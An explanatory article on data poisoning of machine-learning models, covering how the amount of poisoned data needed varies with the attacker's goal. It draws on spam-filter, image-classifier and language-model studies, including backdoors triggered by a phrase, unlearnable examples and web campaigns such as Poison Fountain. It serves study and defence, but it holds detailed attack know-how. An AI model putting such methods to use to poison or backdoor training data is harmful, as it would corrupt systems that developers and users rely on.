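# How the Amount of Poisoned Training Data an Attack Needs Depends on the Attacker's Goal

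## What is a poison budget, and which goals does an attacker choose between?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Attackers often have the opportunity to do this because developers gather much of their data from sources they don't control, such as web pages, uploaded files and incoming email. For example, OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 on web pages that at least three users of the forum Reddit had interacted with. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that a handful of Reddit accounts could therefore have slipped text into the training set.

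The poison budget is how much an attacker must tamper with the training data to reach a goal. Researchers measure it by the number of poisoned examples, their share of the training data, or how strongly the attacker alters each one. The budget depends heavily on the goal, such as whether the attacker wants to make a spam filter useless for everyone or make it block one particular email.

### How a planted example pulls a model

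A spam filter is simple enough that one can work out the effect of poison by hand. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a real filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes trains on emails that carry a label, either spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). For each word $w$ it works out $s_w$, the share of all spam emails that contain the word, and $h_w$, the share of all ham emails that contain it. The raw score of the word is

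$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Word scores range from 0, for a word that occurs only in ham, to 1, for a word that occurs only in spam. The filter shifts the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new email into one message score. By default, it labels the email ham if the message score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

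Suppose the training set holds 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The word "meeting" occurs in 1,000 ham emails and 50 spam emails, so its raw score is about 0.05. An attacker then sends 101 junk emails containing the word, and the filter retrains on them as spam. The score rises to 0.13, which has little effect. If the 101 emails instead contain a supplier's name that occurs in ten ham emails and no spam, the name's score rises from 0 to 0.91. The name's score moves much further because far fewer of the original emails contained it.

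Neural networks do not count words, but poison pulls them in a similar way. A network has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. Training repeatedly takes a small batch $B$ of examples and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(B, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

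Here $\eta$ sets the step length. If the attacker adds a poison set $D_p$ to the clean data $D$, training minimises their combined loss. Each poisoned example in a batch contributes to the direction of that batch's step, and clean examples with similar inputs counteract its contribution.

Large models usually go through this process at least twice. Pretraining is the long first stage, which uses broad data, mostly web text in the case of a language model. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that shapes the model for use, for example as an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can try to poison pretraining data by publishing web pages, which anyone can do, but fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom the attacker would have to infiltrate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number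 of Poison Samples*, note that researchers have done much less work on how practical this second route is.

### The four goals

An **indiscriminate attack**, also called an availability attack, aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. Nelson and colleagues did this to the spam filter SpamBayes with emails that contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, which made legitimate mail look like spam. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attacker succeeds when the user switches the filter off. A routine accuracy check on emails kept out of training would show the damage. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its catalogue of attacks that standard performance metrics usually reveal this kind of poisoning.

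A **subpopulation attack** targets one natural group of inputs, such as all mail about a certain tender. The attacker does not need to know the individual emails in advance, because the error is meant to spread to unseen members of the group. The damage is hard to see in overall accuracy. If the group makes up 1% of the mail and the filter gets every one of those emails wrong, total accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. A tester can find the damage by measuring accuracy for each group separately, but only if they think to check the right group.

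In a **targeted attack**, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one input chosen in advance, and does not alter that input at test time. For example, a contractor might want a spam filter to block a rival's bid. In an experiment by Nelson and colleagues, the attacker guessed the words of one legitimate email and sent spam full of those words. When the attacker sent 100 such emails against an inbox of 5,000 and guessed half of the target's words correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

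They also tried a defence that measures how each incoming email affects accuracy on a small validation set, and discards the email if accuracy drops too far. In preliminary tests, it caught every one of the broad, dictionary-style attack emails without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not tell the focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because they harm the filter's accuracy on a future email that is not in the validation set.

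A **backdoor** is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a phrase or a circumstance. A tester who does not know the trigger will see the model behave normally. For example, a backdoored spam filter might sort mail correctly but let any message with a certain odd phrase into the inbox. Nelson and colleagues did not test this, since they assumed that the victim always labels the attacker's emails as spam, but they remarked that poisoned emails labelled as ham (legitimate mail) could put spam in the inbox. For most backdoors, the attacker must both poison the training data and later place the trigger in an input.

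Jagielski and colleagues describe all these goals with two quantities. Target damage is the harm the attacker wants, and collateral damage is harm elsewhere, which might reveal the attack. An indiscriminate attack targets the whole data distribution, so it has no collateral damage to avoid. A subpopulation attack targets a group and a targeted attack targets a few points, and both must avoid harm outside their target. A backdoor attack can target every possible input with the trigger added, but it must not harm natural inputs. These demands are compatible as long as natural inputs hardly ever contain the trigger.

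| Goal | Success in a spam filter | Ordinary test that would reveal it | Poison count | Poisoned fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate attack | So much legitimate mail is lost that the user abandons the filter | Accuracy on held-out email | | |
| Subpopulation attack | Mail about one tender goes to the spam folder | Accuracy by group, if the tester picks the right group | | |
| Targeted attack | One rival's bid goes to the spam folder | None, short of testing that email | | |
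| Backdoor | Any email with the trigger phrase reaches the inbox | None, short of testing with the trigger | | |

The two columns for the amount of poison are empty because the attacker's goal alone does not determine it. The poison count, $k$, and the poisoned fraction, $k/n$ for a training set of $n$ examples, also depend on the kind of model, the stage of training, the attacker's knowledge and how often the attack has to work.

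The division of goals goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), written with network intrusion detectors in mind. They distinguished attacks that alter the training data from attacks that only probe a finished model. They also distinguished attacks that let intrusions through from attacks that cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Finally, they placed attacks on a continuous spectrum of specificity, from a single point to a very general class of points. Backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017, and in 2020 Jagielski and colleagues added subpopulation attacks midway along the spectrum.

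Later work classifies attacks slightly differently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers and used three classes: indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor. NIST discusses subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) treated backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. The meaning of "availability" has also changed. Nelson and colleagues called the attack on a single bid a targeted availability attack because it blocked wanted mail, but most authors now use "availability" only for indiscriminate attacks.

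### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, an attempt is an input that contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, and measured the success rate as the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. They also measured clean accuracy, the percentage of outputs that stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger. To check that the backdoor was precise, they measured near-trigger accuracy on prompts with a phrase similar to the trigger. In work on classifiers, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model labels correctly.

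A targeted attack aims at a single input, so its success rate has to be measured across repeated training runs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained 32 models and counted those that gave a chosen image the wrong label the attacker wanted. Their 40% success rate with three poisoned images is therefore the attacker's chance of success before training starts, not the share of inputs that a model gets wrong. For indiscriminate and subpopulation attacks, the natural measure is the fall in accuracy, either over all inputs or within the group. Comparisons of budgets across goals are therefore limited, because a 50% success rate for a backdoor and a ten-point fall in accuracy measure different things.

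### What goes into the budget

Counting poisoned examples sounds straightforward until one asks what the attacker did to them. An attacker may add new examples or modify existing ones. Nelson and colleagues added emails, which explains their odd-looking figure of 101: added to 10,000 clean messages, 101 make up 1% of the enlarged set. An attacker who modifies examples leaves $n$ unchanged and also removes some honest evidence. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers both cases with a single count, the number of items by which the clean and poisoned datasets differ:

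$$|D \,\triangle\, \tilde{D}| \le r$$

Under this count, adding or deleting an example counts as one unit. Replacing an example counts as two, because it combines a deletion and an addition. Deletion has received little attention, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025).

Poisoning attacks also differ in how they treat labels. In the crudest method, label flipping, the attacker gives an unchanged input a wrong label, which a human reviewer could spot. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct to a reviewer. This suits cases where somebody else does the labelling, as when antivirus software labels the files that strangers submit to a malware database. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. The attacker's emails in the 2008 spam attack really were spam, so that attack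 was clean-label, years before the term was current.

For images, the budget also includes how much each one is altered. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and a common rule allows the attacker to change each value by at most 8. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) applied this limit to four published attacks and found each one less effective than in its original setting. Some of the original poison images were not clean-label as claimed, including a picture of a cat distorted beyond recognition. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe an attack that alters every image in a dataset to make the dataset useless for training. The poisoned fraction is 100%, so the attacker can keep the budget small only by changing each image very little.

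For text, length matters in a similar way. When Nelson and colleagues' dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as all the original mail together. A poison budget that is tiny as a share of messages can therefore be very large as a share of tokens.

An attacker who knows more may need less poisoned data. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows nothing about the next email does best to include every possible word, while one who knows the email needs only the words in it. Researchers call an attacker white-box if they know the training data, the model and the training settings, black-box if they know almost nothing, and grey-box if they fall in between. Reported success rates depend heavily on how much the attacker is assumed to know. Three of the attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran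 succeeded 69% to 92% of the time in close to their original settings, but less than 20% of the time against model designs the attacker had not prepared for. Knowledge of the target also matters. One targeted attack worked only 7% of the time once the researchers mirrored the target photograph left to right.

The right assumption depends on the question. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* assumes the attacker has full knowledge, because a proof of safety must hold against the best-informed attacker. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) models an attacker who can only publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them. For that attacker, the number of pages published is a different budget from the number that reach the training set.

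### Why the unit matters

The same percentage of poisoned data can take very different amounts of work to produce, depending on the size of the training set. One per cent of 50,000 images is 500, which a determined person could produce in an afternoon, while one per cent of a billion documents is ten million, which would take a publishing operation. Percentages were nevertheless the standard way to state a poison budget for years.

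Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned data is a sound basis for comparing experiments. They held it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned examples changed in proportion. Success rates changed considerably with dataset size and followed no consistent trend across attacks, so they concluded that the percentage alone is not enough. Their own benchmark allows 25 poisoned images among 2,500 for fine-tuning and 500 among 50,000 for training from scratch, which is 1% in both cases but a twentyfold difference in count.

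The percentage can also make a realistic threat look remote. Carlini and Terzis calculated that, at the rates used in earlier attacks on image classifiers, an attacker would have to alter about a million images in the dataset behind CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, which they called unrealistic. Their own backdoor needed 300 images, or 0.01% of a dataset of three million. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough to backdoor a language model. For their largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

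A fixed number of poisoned items makes up a smaller share of the data as the dataset grows. Five hundred poisoned items are 1% of 50,000 and 0.00005% of a billion. A reviewer who draws 10,000 items at random from the smaller set can expect to find about 100 poisoned ones, while a sample of the same size from the larger set has roughly a one-in-200 chance of containing any. A bigger dataset therefore protects the developer if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but mostly helps the attacker hide if the attack needs a fixed count.

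## How much poison does it take to lower a model's overall accuracy?

An attacker who wants errors everywhere has to counteract nearly all of the clean data at once, so an indiscriminate attack needs a lot of poison. In experiments from 2023, poison equal to 3% of the clean data lowered the accuracy of image networks by 6 to 14 percentage points, and the attacker had to know both the network's design and the clean training set. Junk text harms language models even less. A small language model trained on text with 20% random tokens had a loss only about 1% higher.

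### Two nested problems

Researchers write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{test}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over a dataset. In the inner problem, the developer trains the model on the clean data and the poison together, which produces the parameters $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses, from all poison sets within the budget, the one that makes the trained model do worst on the test data. Attackers rarely have the developer's test data, so they use similar data of their own.

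Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines this way in 2012. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), the attacker flips the labels of some examples and then shifts those examples to maximise the test error. This is feasible because the inner problem, training the model, has a single best solution, and the attacker can calculate how that solution changes when one poisoned point moves.

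In 2017 Steinhardt, Koh and Liang studied how much an attacker could damage simple classifiers when the developer removes outliers before training. The damage depended heavily on the data. Adding 3% poison raised the test error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23%, while a classifier that told the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart lost little accuracy.

Deep networks are much harder to attack. Their loss has many low points, and where training ends up depends on thousands of small steps. An attacker would have to retrain the network to know exactly what one change to the poison would do, so attackers rely on approximations. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) found in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that earlier attacks using only the training data were weak and often failed. Their own attack, which added 3% poison, lowered the accuracy of a small network on MNIST, a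 collection of handwritten digits, by 1.11 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-18, by 5.54 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

A year later Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, lowered accuracy considerably further by splitting the problem in two. They first damaged a trained model's parameters directly, without using poison. Then they looked for poison that would make ordinary training end at those parameters, a step they call Gradient Canceling. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for both attacks. The amount of poison is given as a percentage of the clean data, so at 100% half of the combined training set is poison.

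| Model and data | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% poison | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

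With 3% poison, the 2023 attacks did much more damage than the 2022 attacks, which is a reason to distrust any claimed limit on the damage that 3% can do. But the 2023 figures overstate the attacker's power, because on MNIST the poisoned images could contain pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poison to the normal range, the damage to the small convolutional network at 3% fell from 9.55 points to 5.87, and a defence that discards examples with unusual gradients brought it down to 4.36.

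### A threshold for reaching bad parameters

Lu and colleagues also asked which bad models an attacker can reach at all. Training comes to rest only where the average gradient is zero, since otherwise the next step would move the parameters again. If training is to stop at some bad parameters $w$, the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data there:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

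The two $g$ terms are the average gradients over the clean and the poisoned examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so the poisoned fraction of the combined set is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, each poisoned example needs a very large gradient, but in a classifier the size of that gradient is limited.

Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, shows where the limit comes from. Let $t$ be the model's score for an example, which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and larger if it does so more confidently. Along the direction of $w$, the gradient of the example's loss is $-t/(1+e^t)$. A poisoned example therefore supports the bad parameters only if they already classify it correctly. But when the model is very confident about an example, the loss is small and the example gives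 little support. The most support any poisoned example can give is about 0.28, at $t \approx 1.28$.

The attacker therefore needs

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w,\, g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{0.28},\; 0\right\}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the bad parameters, and computing it requires no training. If it equals 0.1, then $\tau$ is about 0.36, and the attacker needs at least about 360 poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones to produce the bad parameters, whatever poison they choose.

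Lu and colleagues give an example with three training points, two labelled positive and one negative, where the best the model can do is give every point a two-thirds chance of being positive. Suppose the attacker wants to raise that probability to four-fifths. At the parameters that produce four-fifths, the pull of the clean data against this change has a strength of about 0.185, and dividing by 0.28 gives a threshold of about 0.67. Making the model somewhat more confident therefore takes two poisoned points for the three clean ones.

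The bad models used for the table had $\tau$ values of 1.15 for logistic regression, 0.98 for the small convolutional network, 1.29 for ResNet-18 and 1.08 for ResNet-34. A fully connected network on MNIST had the highest value, 2.48. Because $\tau$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the dataset. At a threshold of 1.29, an attacker would need 64,500 poisoned images if the training set had 50,000 clean ones.

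Those values use the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found to be the better guide in practice. Their proven bound for more than two classes is weaker. With ten classes, a poisoned example can give about four times as much support, so the proven minimum for ResNet-18 is closer to 0.33. For deep networks, the condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so an attacker above the threshold may still fail.

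The experiments fit the theory reasonably well. On a toy problem with 200 points, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 100% to zero once the poison reached the threshold. On MNIST, an attacker with as much poison as clean data could not reach parameters whose threshold was above 1.

The threshold $\tau$ is the amount of poison needed to produce one exact set of parameters. An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy can use much less. The target ResNet-18 was 21.69 points less accurate than the clean one, and Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 13.73 points with 3% poison, about a fortieth of $\tau$.

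The threshold also depends on things that have no effect on accuracy. Halving every parameter of a logistic regression leaves all its predictions the same and only makes it less confident. Yet when Lu and colleagues halved the target parameters, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 22.97 points to 44.11. So this theorem does not rule out an indiscriminate attack that needs little poison. Work on malicious noise in learning theory provides a bound that relates the poisoned fraction to the error itself.

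Regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, is an exception. With the usual squared loss, an example's influence grows without limit as its value moves further from the prediction. The simplest regression is an average. If 1,000 measurements have a mean of 10, adding one value of 10,020 raises the mean to 20, and so does adding ten values of 1,020. Lu and colleagues prove that for this kind of regression an attacker can reach any target parameters with any nonzero amount of poison, as long as there is no limit on how extreme the values can be. In their experiments, the fewer poisoned points there were, the further they lay from the real data. A developer can remove much of this advantage by rejecting impossible values.

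### Unlearnable examples

One family of indiscriminate attacks ruins the accuracy of deep networks, but it has to alter nearly all the training data. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a way for people to protect their photographs from unwanted training. The method adds a faint pattern to each image, chosen to make the training loss as small as possible. The network fits the pattern and learns little about what the picture shows, so it performs poorly on test images, which lack the pattern.

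That mechanism also explains why the method fails when some of the data stays clean. A mislabelled image trains the network toward a wrong answer, whereas an unlearnable one hardly changes the network once it has picked up the pattern, so the network learns from the clean images as usual. Huang and colleagues trained one network on a mixture of 20% clean and 80% altered images and another on the clean 20% alone, and concluded that the altered images contributed nothing. The attacker has in effect deleted 80% of the dataset, which lowers accuracy if clean images are scarce but has very little effect if the remaining 20% is still a large number of images.

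Later work has mostly agreed. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tested mixtures of clean and altered pet photographs and concluded that the method protects only the people who use it. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), networks trained on mixtures were generally slightly more accurate than networks trained on the clean part alone. The paper's own method, however, lowered accuracy slightly below the clean-only level when 10% to 30% of the images were altered.

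One result points the other way. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a network trained on the clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% accuracy, but only 69.68% once the altered half was added. If other groups can reproduce this, altered images can lower accuracy rather than just fail to improve it, and the comparison with deletion no longer holds. Even so, the attacker controlled half of the training set.

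An attacker who targets a single class can alter less data. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), accuracy on fully altered CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds, dropped to nearly 0%, while the other classes were largely unaffected. The attacker still had to alter every image in the targeted class, but each class is only a tenth of the dataset.

### Junk text and language models

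Language models already learn from text that contains a lot of junk, so researchers can test how much more it takes to harm them. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models the size of GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. On four text-classification tests, the model trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for the model trained without added noise.

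Their explanation is that random strings never look like real text. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and learning how gibberish continues has little bearing on predicting how an English sentence continues. The noise mostly uses up the model's capacity. But when Ru and colleagues drew 5% noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points with one type of classifier on top of the model, though not with another.

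Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, started with 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added up to eight times as much text with the words of each document in random order. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with any amount of scrambled text. Given enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the scrambled text than without it, except in the mixture with the most scrambled text, where it did worse but the gap was still shrinking when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can still learn from scrambled documents which words belong together.

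Junk text mainly wastes computing time, because the model has to train on it, and this matters to a developer with a tight budget. The experiments used small pools of text and mostly measured loss, which might miss some kinds of damage. Mohri and colleagues expect, but did not test, that text that looks normal but is false would have a different effect. For example, a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen should learn it as fact.

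Models that have already finished pretraining can deteriorate faster. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on about a million tokens of Twitter posts. They defined junk as short, very popular posts and compared it with long posts that nobody had responded to. On a set of school science questions, the model scored 72.1% with no junk, 71.2% with 20% junk, 69.3% with 50%, 64.1% with 80% and 57.2% with junk alone. When they defined junk by shallow or attention-seeking content instead, the model's score didn't drop until the last step, when it fell from 77.6% at 80% junk to 67.7% at 100%. A modest share of better text prevented most of the decline, much as a few clean images can keep a network accurate when the rest of its training images are unlearnable.

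### Campaigns to spoil AI models

Since 2025 some opponents of AI have tried to lower the overall accuracy of commercial models. The best known project is Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project asks website owners to pass poisoned material to the crawlers that collect training data, and that its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a wider movement that hopes to make chatbots too unreliable to be worth using. Nepenthes and Iocaine, two tools released in January 2025, have the more limited purpose of wasting crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages, and any effect on training is a by-product.

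*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of this material reaches training datasets. The researchers searched the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three sources that Reddit users had disclosed, including 495 from Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain. They found another 4,353 on two websites run by the developer of Iocaine. They also searched two crawls in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents.

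One page in 443 million is about 0.0000002%. Even all of the roughly 4,900 archived documents would have made up only about 0.001% of a dataset that size. To reach 1%, a campaign would need about 4.4 million documents to pass filtering. Poison Fountain's text passed a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters 13% of the time, so crawlers would have to collect around 34 million pages of it. Even a 20% share of random tokens did little harm to Ru and colleagues' models.

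These counts are probably too low. AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, and Zhang and colleagues could check only the sources they knew about. AI developers can't count on filters to remove the rest, either. Human reviewers found errors in about two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for a well-known code dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Poison Fountain's code passes because it is well formed, which is what those filters check. So far, the campaigns have stayed out of training data mostly because they are small. Poison Fountain's developer, for example, wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit forum.

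There is no good evidence of an effect on trained models. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary draws on web pages at the time of the query, so the false report doesn't mean that anyone had corrupted the underlying model's training.

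The 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues backdoored language models of several sizes all taught the same response to the same trigger, so their result doesn't apply to these campaigns. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, with a fabricated sports team in one document and a reversed condition in code in another. Each error has to outweigh all the correct text on its subject, and the other errors do little to reinforce it. The rabies story came closer to a workable method, since a group that repeats one false claim only has to outweigh whatever else people have written about that claim.

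## What does it cost to corrupt one group of inputs or one topic?

An attacker who wants errors in a single group only has to outweigh the clean data about that group, so a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough. In one experiment with a face classifier, adding 29 mislabelled images to 7,000 clean ones raised the error rate in one group by 50 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to attacks on a single topic in a language model or a single word in an image generator. But some groups are much harder to corrupt than others. In a set of census records, one group took more than three times as much poisoned data to corrupt as another of about the same size.

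### Defining the group and the goal

A subpopulation attack needs a group of inputs $P$, a wanted label $y_t$ and a success threshold $r$. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, count the attack as a success if the poisoned model $f$ gives the wanted label to at least a share $r$ of the group:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y_t] \;\ge\; r$$

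The term in the sum is 1 if the model gives input $x$ the wanted label and 0 if it doesn't. In the spam filter example, $P$ could be all mail about one tender, $y_t$ could be the label "spam" and $r$ could be one half. The attack size is the smallest number of poisoned examples that reaches the threshold, divided by the number of clean examples. Rose and colleagues set $r$ at 50% because a few outliers had often determined the attack size when they required 100%.

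Jagielski and colleagues use a looser definition, in which any wrong label counts and there is no threshold. They report how much the error rate rises inside and outside the group. They pick groups in two ways. FeatureMatch uses annotations that come with the data, such as a person's age bracket and ethnicity. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on similar data of their own, then clusters examples for which the network computes similar internal values, usually into 100 clusters.

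ClusterMatch usually does more damage, apparently because the network already treats the examples in a cluster alike. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 photographs using the network's last layer, error in the five worst-hit groups rose by an average of 32.7 percentage points, compared with 18.7 when they clustered by raw pixels.

### Damage inside and outside the group

The attack uses label flipping, in which the attacker adds examples of the group from their own data, all with the same wrong label. Jagielski and colleagues added half, one or two poisoned examples for every clean one in the group. The table shows the one-to-one results, averaged over the five worst-hit groups in each dataset. VGG-16, an image network, and BERT, a language model from Google, had both been pretrained on other data.

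| Task | Model | Poisoned examples per group | Rise in error inside the group (points) | Rise in error outside (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs of faces (UTKFace) | VGG-16 | about 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Object in a small photograph (CIFAR-10) | VGG-16 | about 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Positive or negative film review (IMDB) | BERT | about 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Income from census records (UCI Adult) | Small network | about 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

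The attack did the least damage on the film reviews, but doubling the poisoned data raised the average damage in the five worst-hit groups to 30.3 points. The attack also lowered accuracy on groups chosen by annotation. With two poisoned records for every clean one, the income model's accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

The worst-hit group of faces had 29 images in a training set of 7,000. The attacker added 29 more faces of the same kind, labeled with the wrong gender, equal to 0.41% of the clean data. The model now had as many wrong labels as right ones for this group, and its error rate on the group rose by 50 percentage points, about what one would expect if it were guessing. The other 6,971 clean images did little to correct the error because they showed other kinds of faces.

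Suppose the developer had collected 70,000 images, still with only 29 of this kind. If the model treats the group separately, 29 poisoned images should do about as much damage as before, even though they would equal only 0.04% of the clean data. If the developer had collected ten times as many faces of every kind, the group would have 290 images and the attacker would need about 290 poisoned ones. More data therefore increases the number of poisoned images needed only to the extent that it includes more of the attacked group. Jagielski and colleagues did not test this directly, because they never enlarged the dataset while keeping a group's size fixed.

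They did prove a version of it for an idealised learner that gives each group the most common label among its training examples. An attacker can change the label this learner gives the smallest group by outnumbering the group's clean examples with poisoned ones. If there are 1,000 examples and the smallest group makes up 1% of the population they come from, 20 poisoned examples are enough with at least 99.3% probability. Real networks don't follow the majority so strictly. Even with two poisoned examples for every clean one, no group's accuracy fell to zero.

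The table also makes the attack look stronger than it would usually be, because it covers only the worst-hit of about 100 groups. Some groups were also tiny. A group with 29 training images would have had about 25 test images, so the 50-point rise probably comes from about a dozen errors. The attacker also knew which type of network the developer used. When Jagielski and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, average damage in the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 points to 15.7.

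### Why groups of the same size can differ in cost

Rose and colleagues attacked thousands of groups and found no strong correlation between a group's size and the amount of poisoned data needed to corrupt it. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They ran the attacks on the census records and on 1,430 artificial datasets with two features each.

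Where the two classes overlapped, attacking most groups took little poison. In one such dataset, the largest amount needed for any attack shown was equal to 3.5% of the clean data. The amount varied much more where the classes were well separated, and in one dataset it ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

The best predictor of how much poisoned data an attack needed was how much worse a model had to do on other inputs to misclassify the group. To measure this, Rose and colleagues generated many models that misclassified at least half of the group, took the one with the lowest loss on the clean data, and compared its loss with the clean model's. The smaller the difference, the less poisoned data the attack needed.

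When the boundary between classes is straight, a group at the edge of its class is easier to corrupt because the boundary can move past it and affect little else. If other members of the class surround the group, the boundary can't move past it without putting them on the wrong side too, so the attacker also has to outweigh their influence on the boundary.

Two groups in the census records both consist of women in clerical jobs who earn 50,000 dollars a year or less, and differ only in whether the census lists them as "unmarried" or "not in family". The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Yet attacking the "unmarried" group took poison equal to 2% of the clean data, or about 310 records, while attacking the "not in family" group took 7%, or about 1,100.

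Rose and colleagues looked for an everyday explanation for such differences. Among groups of similar size, attacks tended to need less poisoned data if more people with the same features earned above 50,000 dollars. But the amount needed still varied widely among groups that were similar in both respects, so a developer can't tell from a description which groups are most exposed.

Some of the high poison counts may simply be due to weak attacks. The method is to pick a bad model to aim for and then search for poisoned points that produce it. For one artificial group, this took 87 poisoned points with one choice of bad model and 647 with another.

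These results are compatible with those of Jagielski and colleagues. The majority-vote argument relies on a model being able to change its answers for one group without changing them for the others. A linear model often can't do that, but a large network comes much closer.

### Are larger models easier to corrupt?

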